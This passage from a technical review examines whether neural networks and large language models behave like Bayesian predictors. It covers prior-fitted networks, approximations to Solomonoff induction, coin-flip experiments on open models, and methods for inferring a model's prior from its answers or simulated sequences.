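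There is also reason to doubt that PFLM's success on text comes from Bayesian inference over synthetic languages. A system of at most 32 nodes probably cannot reproduce the vocabulary of English. Nagler's theorem suggests that exact Bayesian forecasts would settle on the closest synthetic language, in which case they would eventually stop improving, but PFLM's forecasts kept improving as the context grew. PFLM may therefore rely on a more general method, such as matching and copying, which also helps on many synthetic languages. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter similarly found that their small networks switched to copying the nearest example when a context became too improbable under the prior.

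### Random programs as a prior

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used a broader prior, over computer programs. They were approximating Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian prediction in which every program is a possible explanation of the data and shorter programs are more probable. The probability of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

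No computer can calculate this exactly, because some programs run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopped each after 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long.

They had no exact answer for these data either, but they could calculate an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. A Bayesian mixture's total loss on a sequence is at most minus the logarithm of the prior probability of any program that produces it. If the seven instructions are equally probable, the limit for the whole output of a 20-instruction program is about 56 bits, compared with more than 1,000 bits for guessing uniformly among the 17 symbols. All the networks did better than the limit, but the limit is loose, so this does not show that they were close to the ideal.

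Grau-Moya and colleagues could measure how close their models came to an exact Bayesian predictor on another source, a family of binary Markov chains in which the number of relevant past symbols varies. The largest transformer matched the predictor on sequences of the training length. On sequences four times as long, the transformers failed, while LSTMs continued to predict well. To address the problem of length, PFLM was trained on contexts of up to a million bytes.

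Training transformers on random programs made them only slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random programs need not give high probability to tasks that matter to people, whereas human-written text is closely related to those tasks.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much this can matter when a network only approximates the ideal predictor. Let η be the network's total excess log loss in bits, averaged over the prior, and let w be the prior probability of the source that produced the data. The network's total squared error on that source is at most about

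1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

The first term comes from having to identify the source, and the second from the approximation. If w is one in a million and η is only 0.01 bits, the first term is about 20 bits and the second is 10,000.

Li and Teng prove that the second term cannot be removed in general. Suppose an opening has probability one in a million under the prior, and a network guesses at random for the next 10,000 binary symbols whenever it sees that opening. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, but the network fails every time on a source that always starts that way. The extra error averaged over sources drawn from the prior is only proportional to η. The theorem does not imply that trained networks fail in this way.

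### Choosing the prior to suit the data

The obvious remedy is to make the sources of interest more probable under the prior. For PFLM, this meant choosing the generator's settings by how well training on the generated data transferred to natural language. Natural text therefore influenced PFLM's prior, although the model never trained on it.

This could not have passed on much information about any particular language. Choosing the best of 1,000 settings, for example, conveys at most 10 bits, too few to specify an English word of average length. But it makes the Wikipedia results an optimistic estimate of how well a prior would work if its designers had fixed it in advance.

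Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich show that samples from their prior resemble text in several ways, including symbol frequencies and how slowly the dependence between symbols declines with distance. This resemblance may help to explain why PFLM works on text. However, they took those samples at the settings that best matched these statistics, not at the settings they used for training, so the evidence for the resemblance comes from different data than PFLM was trained on.

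### A prior in the starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), used a chosen prior differently, to set the starting weights of an LSTM. Their prior covers formal languages, such as the set of strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, and gives more probability to languages with short definitions. For each sampled language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

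A network prepared this way learns a new language by changing its weights, so this is not in-context learning. On 56 new formal languages, it needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for the task, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of LSTM on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The prepared network's perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one, a difference of only 0.006 bits per word. The prior had a larger effect when data were scarce. For a small network trained on 1/32 of the words, perplexity was 51.2 with preparation and 57.4 without, a difference of 0.16 bits per word. This fits Bayes' rule, under which a prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

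The prior also affected specific behaviour. One of its building blocks repeats a unit any number of times, and the prepared network handled deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Another produces matching copies, and the prepared network's predictions improved more when a sentence followed an identical one. The prepared network's advantage on one of two sets of grammar tests disappeared when the researchers left out the items on nesting.

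*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that good starting weights are not a prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior affects the result no matter how long the calculation runs, but nothing in the network's later training keeps it near its starting weights. When the training sets were small, McCoy and Griffiths trained on each formal language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the networks overfitted.

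They also tested strings of n As followed by n Bs. The network was trained on 1,000 strings, with n no higher than 16, and scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, or up to n = 45 when trained on 100,000 strings. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for every n.

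The objection about training time does not apply to PFLM, because its weights stay fixed while it learns from the context. A related objection is that PFLM may have acquired general mechanisms for finding patterns without representing a distribution over graphs. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* makes a similar argument about training on formal languages, which it says gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages.

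### Adding a chosen prior to a language model

Other researchers start with an existing language model and train it further on synthetic tasks. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about three million synthetic tables written out as text. The tables came from the generator used to train TabICL, a prior-fitted network. For the first million or so, the researchers kept only test cases that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had predicted correctly.

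The table gives average accuracy on real datasets, in percent.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen before | Qwen after | Random forest | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| 128 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 80.9 |

Before the extra training, going from 8 to 512 examples raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Afterwards, the same increase raised accuracy by 17 points, while the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 73.8% to 73.2%. The model had evidently become better at learning from tables in context.

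It is harder to tell whether its errors reflect the new prior. The synthetic tasks had at most ten classes, and the model did poorly on real tasks with more. But class numbers above nine can take more than one token, which could cause the same problem. Dong and colleagues attribute the model's weak results on exchange-rate data to training on independent rows. That explanation is incomplete, because TabICL also trained on independent rows, yet on one of these datasets, with 512 examples, it was right 71.1% of the time and the language model 49.6%. The language model also received every number rounded to an integer from 0 to 999, which may have removed information it needed.

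Dong and colleagues report that shuffling the examples does not change accuracy on average. Individual predictions could still depend on the order, and the model's final answers already combine results from five orders. The main results are accuracies, which do not measure how close the probabilities are to a posterior predictive.

A smaller task allows a direct comparison with Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The latent task is how much weight the user gives to departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight has five possible values, so a program can calculate the exact posterior. They trained one version of each model on this Bayesian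 program's recommendations and another on the users' actual choices.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the Gemma 2 versions of these models. The version trained on the program's recommendations matched the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices and about a third for the original model. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change how often either fine-tuned version matched the program. When the version trained on recommendations differed from the program, it gave an average of 52% probability to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, a preference that random errors would not produce.

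The version trained on users' choices scored lower, even though prior-fitted networks also learn from actual outcomes. One possible reason is that a single choice is a noisy signal, and finite training may not average out the noise. The two targets also differ slightly, because the program recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, which is not always the one the user is most likely to choose.

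Tsvilodub and colleagues also recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the activations of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately from the version trained on the program's recommendations. Changing these estimates partly changed that version's recommendations. However, the accuracy of the estimates in a given case did not predict how close the model's probabilities were to the program's. Fine-tuning on a chosen prior produced behaviour that resembles Bayesian prediction under that prior, but the model does not consistently follow Bayes' rule when turning its internal estimates into forecasts.

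## Inferring a language model's prior from its answers

The designers of the networks in the previous section wrote the prior themselves. Nobody wrote a language model's prior, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. If they pick a prior that fits the answers and then cite the fit as evidence that the model is Bayesian, their argument is circular unless the prior also predicts answers that they didn't use to choose it.

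### A prior from two forecasts

Suppose that a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 before any flip and 0.75 after one head. A common choice of prior for a coin is the Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act like heads and tails seen in advance. After k heads in n flips, the forecast for heads is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. The model's two forecasts give two equations:

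```
a / (a + b)           = 0.70
(a + 1) / (a + b + 1) = 0.75
```

The only solution is a = 3.5 and b = 1.5. This fit is not yet evidence for the description, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any pair of forecasts in which the second is higher. But the prior also implies a forecast of 5.5/15, or about 0.37, after two heads in ten flips. If the model forecasts 0.55 instead, the description is wrong.

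That failure might only mean that the prior is not a Beta distribution. A prior split equally between biases of 0.513 and 0.887 also gives 0.70 and then 0.75, but after two heads in ten flips it gives 0.51. A forecast after one tail is a more general test. If the bias is fixed, head–tail and tail–head must be equally probable, so

0.70 × 0.25 = 0.30 × P(heads after one tail)

and the forecast after a tail must be 0.583 under any prior whatever. A model that says 0.45 has no prior over fixed biases.

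Small measurement errors also matter. If the second forecast were 0.74 instead of 0.75, a + b would be 6.5 instead of 5, and the forecast after two heads in ten flips would be 0.40. If it were 0.76, a + b would be 4 and that later forecast would be 0.34. Rewording a prompt can easily move a forecast by more than one percentage point, so researchers need many wordings and many contexts to estimate even this simple prior.

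### Coin flips in open models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran this kind of experiment on openly available models, most with 2 to 8 billion weights. To find each model's starting point, they compared the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" after each of 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads.

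A starting forecast gives only the average of a model's prior, not how concentrated that prior is. The forecast may also not be about coins, because a network trained on text should predict what people write after such a phrase, and people may write "heads" more often than coins land heads. Some of the models also split "tails" into more than one token.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the coin's bias as the percentage of flips that come up heads. This had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

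Flips in the prompt changed the forecasts more than the description of the coin's bias did. For Llama 3.1 8B, three flips brought the forecasts much closer to the true bias, though even 100 did not bring them all the way. A Bayesian who trusted the prompt would give the description more weight, since a reliable statement of the bias is more informative than any number of flips. A Beta prior can't explain this result because it doesn't specify how a sentence should change its parameters a and b.

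To study the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They compared the models' forecasts with a Beta rule that discounts old flips:

```
after heads:  a ← γa + 1,  b ← γb
after tails:  a ← γa,      b ← γb + 1
forecast for heads:  a / (a + b)
```

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary rule. With a smaller γ, each new flip reduces the weight of everything before it, including the prior. The ordinary rule reproduced the general shape of the forecasts, and the discounted rule fitted some of them almost perfectly. These are the fitted values of γ:

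| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | not given |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | not given |

Gupta and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned versions generally have a lower γ. This is true of two of the three pairs, but in the third, Mistral, the instruction-tuned version has the higher γ.

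They conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most errors come from poor priors, not from faulty updates. The fitted values of γ make this conclusion hard to accept for several of the models. After many flips, the latest flip supplies a share 1 − γ of the forecast, which is 12% for the base Llama model, 53% for its instruction-tuned version and 69% for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The rule implies that, on a fair coin that never changes, the forecasts would keep fluctuating however long the sequence, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for the base Llama model and 30 for the tuned version. Under Laplace's rule, the standard deviation after 100 flips is about 5 points. The discount also shrinks the prior's weight quickly enough that, at the tuned Llama model's γ of 0.47, it falls to less than a thousandth after ten flips, so the prior can't explain errors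 after that point.

Discounting is reasonable in this experiment because the coin's bias changed. A Bayesian who expected changes would do something similar, as the switching coin showed. But a prior that expects changes is different from a prior over fixed biases, and it needs its own test. Researchers could fit γ on sequences from a coin whose bias changes, then use it to predict the same model's forecasts for a coin whose bias stays fixed.

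### Larger models that overshoot

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) later found a different error. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights. They told each model that it was predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias, showed it 100 flips one at a time in a conversation, and repeatedly asked it to predict the next flip by answering A or B. They swapped the meanings of the two letters and averaged the results, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. The coins had biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and they compared the predictions with Laplace's rule.

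The forecasts generally moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to one half, but larger models' forecasts were often close to 0 or 1 while the reference stayed near the true bias.

No Beta prior can produce overshooting in both directions, because its forecast is a weighted average of the starting forecast and the observed frequency of heads, and so always falls between them. Discounting makes individual forecasts more variable but leaves their long-run average at the true bias, so it can't explain the overshooting either. A prior that allowed only very unfair coins would overshoot. After 75 heads in 100 flips, its forecast would be close to the nearest bias it allowed, perhaps 0.95. Such a prior would also produce extreme forecasts for a fair coin whenever one side was clearly ahead, which is easy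 to check.

The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is heads, every time. A model that learned from rewards to pick the answer most likely to be right should therefore put nearly all its probability on heads when asked to "predict the next flip". Under the reward formula given earlier, with β = 0.1, a forecast of 75% becomes a 99.8% chance of answering heads. Such a model could overshoot even if it had estimated the bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues connect the overshooting with earlier evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, but they tested no base models, so their experiment can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

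The two sets of measurements do not contradict each other. Gupta's team measured how models continue a sentence, using mostly smaller models and including base versions, while Samanta's team asked tuned models for a choice. They disagree about how far the results generalise. Samanta's team call the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta's team reported "highly circumstantial", and their own data support this. When they put the same flips in a single prompt instead of a conversation, the smaller models' forecasts changed visibly. An effective prior estimated from one format may therefore not hold in another, even for the same model and coin.

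### Iterated in-context learning

People can't simply report their priors either, so psychologists have developed ways to infer them. One method uses a chain of judgments, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To estimate the model's prior for how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked for his total lifespan. If the answer was 78, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds each.

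Each round draws data d from the current hypothesis h (here, the lifespan), then a new hypothesis h′ from the posterior given d. Suppose that h already follows the prior p(h). Then

```
Σ_h p(h) p(d | h)   = p(d)
Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d)  = p(h′)
```

The first line is the overall probability of the data, and the second averages the posterior over that data, which gives back the prior. The prior is therefore the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that once the hypotheses follow it, they continue to. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it approaches the prior from any starting point.

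The derivation holds only if GPT-4 answers with a random draw from its posterior, and if that posterior is based on the same p(d | h) that the program uses. Zhu and Griffiths say the method's key assumption is that language models act as approximate Bayesian agents. The results therefore can't show that GPT-4 is Bayesian. The fact that the chains converge doesn't show it either, because many procedures unrelated to Bayes' rule also converge.

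In the coin experiment, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how many heads the same coin would give in 100 more. The program then used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. By the last round, most of the estimated proportions of heads were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior and note that it resembles the one found in people.

A program that always repeats the frequency it has just seen would also produce a U shape. If seven of ten flips are heads, it answers 70. Eventually a batch comes up all heads or all tails, and the chain can never leave that value. With the starting points used for GPT-4, about two thirds of the chains would be stuck at one of these extremes after 12 rounds. Reporting an average instead of a random draw has the opposite effect and makes the distribution too narrow. If a predictor has a uniform prior but always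 answers with Laplace's rule, its chain settles on a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.215, compared with 0.289 for the prior. The U shape could therefore reflect GPT-4's prior or the way GPT-4 answers. Zhu and Griffiths did not test the coin prior on other judgments, because a prior has little effect on them in this task.

The researchers ran such a test for judgments of causal strength. They told GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments switched on without a protein and how many of 16 did with it, then asked it to estimate the strength of the protein's effect and of the background causes. Once the chains had settled, they used the resulting prior to predict GPT-4's judgments for samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. They compared this prior with a uniform prior and with one from psychology that favours few, strong causes.

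| Prior | Correlation, protein promotes | Typical error, protein promotes | Correlation, protein prevents | Typical error, protein prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Few, strong causes | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The test predicts new judgments, so it is not circular. The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but its lead over the uniform prior is small. A typical error of 0.19 is also large on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the correlation comes from the data in the prompt, which every prior uses.

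For everyday quantities, such as film running times and the lengths of poems, the most common values in GPT-4's chains matched those from human participants. For the reigns of the pharaohs, the overall distributions differed. People overestimate these reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. So the chains picked up some knowledge that GPT-4 had and the participants lacked.

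Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to future events. The chains gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. In each round, they gave GPT-4 a date for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, and asked when the event itself would occur. A program drew the milestone's date uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's previous answer. The stationary distribution is GPT-4's prior only if GPT-4's own distribution for the milestone's date is also uniform over that interval, and nothing suggests that it is.

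### Stated priors and priors in use

Asking a language model to state its prior is much quicker. In an experiment from *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model given no information about a coin chose a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, which is the uniform prior. When the prompt described the coin as believed to be fair, the model chose 5 and 5. Both are sensible answers to a statistics question, but a model can describe a prior correctly and still make forecasts that don't follow from it. After one head, for example, the second prior implies a probability of 6/11, or about 0.545, that the next flip is heads, but the model might forecast a different number.

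In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) directly compared the two kinds of prior using GPT-3.5-turbo and medical prediction tasks. The latent task was the coefficients of a linear model, one for each patient feature. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the task, and combined the answers into the stated prior.

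To estimate the prior GPT-3.5 was using, they gave it no examples and asked it to make predictions for 25 invented patients as a linear model would. They then calculated which coefficients best reproduced its answers. Repeating this five times for each prompt wording gave a distribution of coefficients. On tasks with real data, a linear model reproduced the answers closely, so the distribution was a reasonable summary of how GPT-3.5 made predictions before seeing examples.

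The stated prior and the prior in use differed on every medical task. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the difference was 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The coefficients in use often clustered around zero, as if GPT-3.5 had little information about which features mattered, although its stated priors were more informative. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has this information but fails to use it when making predictions. The comparison can't rule out that the stated prior is an unreliable description of what the model has learned.

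They then tested whether GPT-3.5 updates its prior in use by Bayes' rule. They calculated the exact posterior from that prior and data on 25 real patients, and compared it with the coefficients that GPT-3.5 appeared to use after reading the same data. The two distributions agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, GPT-3.5's answers after the examples no longer resembled those of any linear model, so there were no meaningful coefficients to compare. The infection data were private, so the researchers could not send them to the model. One success in two usable tests, on a model that was already old in 2025, is weak evidence either way. But the design avoids circularity, because the prior was inferred only from answers GPT-3.5 gave before it saw the patient data, and not from the later answers used in the test.

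Samanta and colleagues found a related gap between what models infer and what they forecast. Their models read 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types, then gave probabilities for the user's type and for the rating of another film. From the 3-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average distance from the exact posterior over types fell from 61 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the distance from the exact forecast of the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some distance was inevitable, because the exact calculation used more detailed information about each type than the models had. Even so, the posterior became more accurate in these results while the forecast became less accurate, so a researcher who recovered a model's beliefs about the latent task would still not know what it would predict.

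### Reading a prior from simulated sequences

The section on exchangeability described another way to recover a prior, which is to generate many long sequences from an empty context and record the fraction of heads in each. This could distinguish between priors that give the same two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.75. If the prior is the Beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 1.5, about 16% of very long sequences will contain more tails than heads, whereas almost none will if the prior is split evenly between the values 0.513 and 0.887.

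Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a general statistical method on this idea. They argue that we are uncertain about a parameter only because we have not seen all the data, so a predictor that can simulate the missing data contains a distribution over the parameter. In one example, the data come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and ten observations give a posterior centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations, drawing each from the forecast given all those before it, and estimated the mean at the end of each run. The distribution of these estimates was very close to the exact posterior. If the same procedure starts with no observations, a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that it returns the prior.

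The method works for any sequence of forecasts that has the martingale property, including some that no prior could have produced, so getting a distribution from the simulation doesn't prove that the model had a prior. Fong and colleagues call this distribution a martingale posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) explains that it is the same as the ordinary posterior when the sequence is exchangeable.

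In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) applied the method to small transformers trained on sequences from a known prior. They call such networks Bayes-filtered transformers, a class that includes prior-fitted networks. They trained one network on coins with uniformly distributed biases. Simulations from an empty prompt gave a nearly uniform distribution of biases, and simulations from a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails gave a distribution that closely matched the exact posterior.

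They also ran an experiment like that of Raventós and colleagues, training a network on a finite list of regression tasks. With eight tasks, the simulated prior was concentrated near those eight. With longer lists, the simulated posterior moved away from the listed tasks and towards the general rule. At intermediate lengths, it approached the general rule early in training and the listed tasks later. The earlier findings about effective priors therefore hold for the distribution over tasks as well as for the predictions.

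Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions is not enough to identify a prior. In one of their examples, two priors for a regression task lead to posteriors with the same average but different shapes after a single observation. Squared error, the measure that Raventós's team used, depends only on the average prediction, so it can't distinguish them. For a suitable next input, though, one full forecast has a single peak and the other has two. Simulation also uses only the network's forecasts, but it reveals more because it uses whole distributions and follows them into long contexts, where different priors eventually lead to different forecasts.

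The method is also most likely to fail on long contexts, because it assumes that the sequences the network generates are exchangeable, at least in the long run. When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network a prompt unlike its training data, the simulated posterior matched neither the list nor the general rule. They do not know whether the network really had a different posterior or the simulation was invalid. Other researchers have tried to check the necessary conditions on TabPFN, but their results have been inconclusive because the checks need an enormous number of simulations.

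We don't know whether the method works on language models. To get coin flips from a language model, a researcher has to describe the coin in the prompt, so the simulation starts from a distribution that already depends on that description. The flips that Falck and colleagues generated also tended to drift towards 1, and a researcher who trusted the simulation would wrongly infer from that drift a prior in which the coin is unfair.

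In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions. They asked the model to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. The average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the shift disappeared when the sequence started with five answers the model had given independently.

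Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The early shift is also a problem for recovering a prior, because under Bayesian prediction the average forecast at step 50 must equal the forecast at step 1. If it has moved, the simulation describes a distribution shaped by the model's own earlier answers instead of the prior it started with. The researchers suggest that this feedback causes the levelling-off, as the growing list of answers gives the model more information about how varied its answers are.

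### Supplying the prior as data

A user who wants to control the prior rather than discover it can put it into the context. In the mint example from the background section, flips from 20 other coins would show that the mint makes only two kinds, and a predictor could then apply the right prior to a new coin. Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to do this in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*. Each training sequence began with 20 example datasets of 50 points each, followed by a marker and then the dataset of interest. Each dataset had its own latent task, a list of eight regression coefficients, but all the tasks in a sequence came from the same prior. The mean of that prior varied between sequences.

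The network's forecasts closely matched those of the reference, a hierarchical Bayesian predictor that first infers the prior from the example datasets and then uses it for the new task. A network trained without the example datasets did worse, but for yes-or-no outcomes its disadvantage had largely disappeared once the new task had 20 examples of its own, because those examples then outweighed the prior.

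The network might simply have treated all the points in the extra datasets and the new task as examples of one task. To check this, Zhu and colleagues kept five examples of a new task fixed and changed only the datasets before them. They compared the network's forecasts with those of two Bayesian predictors, one that pools all the points and one that knows the true prior. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of the predictor that knows the prior, so it was using the example datasets as information about the prior.

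The limits of this control depend on the priors used in training. The researchers varied how often a prior produced extreme coefficients. A network trained only on priors with few extremes handled moderately more, but failed when extremes were so common that the prior had no well-defined average. It needed training on similar priors to handle those. The hierarchical predictor failed on almost the same priors. When the prior's average lay outside the training range and the new task had few examples, the network did better than the hierarchical predictor, which was restricted to averages within that range.

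A supplied prior can badly mislead a network on real data. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict air temperatures, using two example datasets from the same region at other times as the prior. When the training data covered all of 2019, the example datasets lowered the log loss on new data from 2019 from −2.02 to −2.33, with a similar improvement for 2020. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When the training data covered only the first half of 2019 and the test data came from the second half, the same kind of prior raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 and the average squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. A version that treated the example datasets as an unordered set was harmed much less, with a log loss of −0.20 with them and −0.58 without them.

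## Predicting a language model's behaviour from its training text

A prior inferred from a model's answers depends on answers it has already given. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the training text, working out how it should affect a model, and only then testing the model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They began from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, and derived three predictions about accuracy:

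- It rises with how common the task is in that text.
- It rises with the probability of the correct output as a piece of text.
- It rises with the probability of the input, though less strongly.

They expected these effects even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks: reversing a list of words, swapping articles with the preceding word, counting, forming acronyms, applying a linear function, multiplying, sorting, using two kinds of cipher, translating to and from Pig Latin, and recalling birthdays.

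One of the ciphers, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. These scores are out of date, but the reasoning used to predict the difference is still relevant.

### Why likely answers are easier

McCoy and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

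In a cipher, P(input | output) is zero for every output except the correct one, so P(output) should make no difference. But P(output) matters if a network has learned the cipher imperfectly and gives some weight to wrong outputs. In one test, the correct answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose its estimate of P(input | output) was ten times as high for "chanted" as for "changed", but "changed" was 50 times as probable in that sentence. The combined odds would then favour "changed" by five to one. When the researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence to make the correct answer less probable, both models gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

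With a rare shift of ten places, some of GPT-4's answers were unrelated to the message. One was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This also fits the formula, because a model that can extract almost nothing from the input has to rely on P(output).

P(output) is a prior over answers, not over latent tasks. The predicted errors also occur because the network doesn't match the ideal predictor, which would decode likely and unlikely sentences equally well if its training text used the cipher correctly. The size of the effect therefore depends on how poorly a particular network has learned the cipher, which the training text alone doesn't determine. So McCoy and colleagues only make claims of the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y".

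A later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models. Output probability had a significant effect in all but two cases, in one of which the model scored zero on every cipher message. Input probability had little effect on most tasks but a large effect on birthdays, which a model can only know if it has read about the person. The researchers had predicted this pattern. They point out that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks, so the results are evidence that training data matters but not that the models are Bayesian.

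### Counting tasks in open corpora

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of tasks in C4 and the Pile, two public collections of mostly web text. The table shows how often four ways of sorting a list appear in C4, and each model's accuracy on them.

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical order | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
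| Words, reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 15% | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending order | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers, descending order | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

The numbers serve as a control. Both orders are common for numbers, and accuracy is similar in both, so sorting backwards is not much harder in itself.

Frequency also predicted accuracy at counting the words in a list. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the answer is in text and 0.70 with the answer's size. To separate frequency from size, the researchers compared numbers that are at least twice as common as their neighbours with those neighbours. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers, although both groups had the same average size.

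The cipher results fit the prediction less well. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of one, 76% on a shift of three and about 50% on a shift of 13, but below 3% on every other shift. As predicted, it scored highest on the three most common shifts in C4. However, 13 is by far the most common and had the lowest score of the three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

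Counts like these can produce numerical predictions. Alphabetical order is 153 times as common as reverse order, and GPT-4's accuracy on it was 48 points higher, which is 22 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The Pile contains 68 examples of the most common variant of Pig Latin and eight of a rare one, so the same rule predicts a difference of 20 points, and the actual difference was 19 (42% against 23%). But the rule fails for ciphers, where it wrongly predicts that a shift of 13 is easier than a shift of one. It also can't hold for models that score close to 100% on both versions of a task. The rule is an empirical trend and doesn't involve a posterior.

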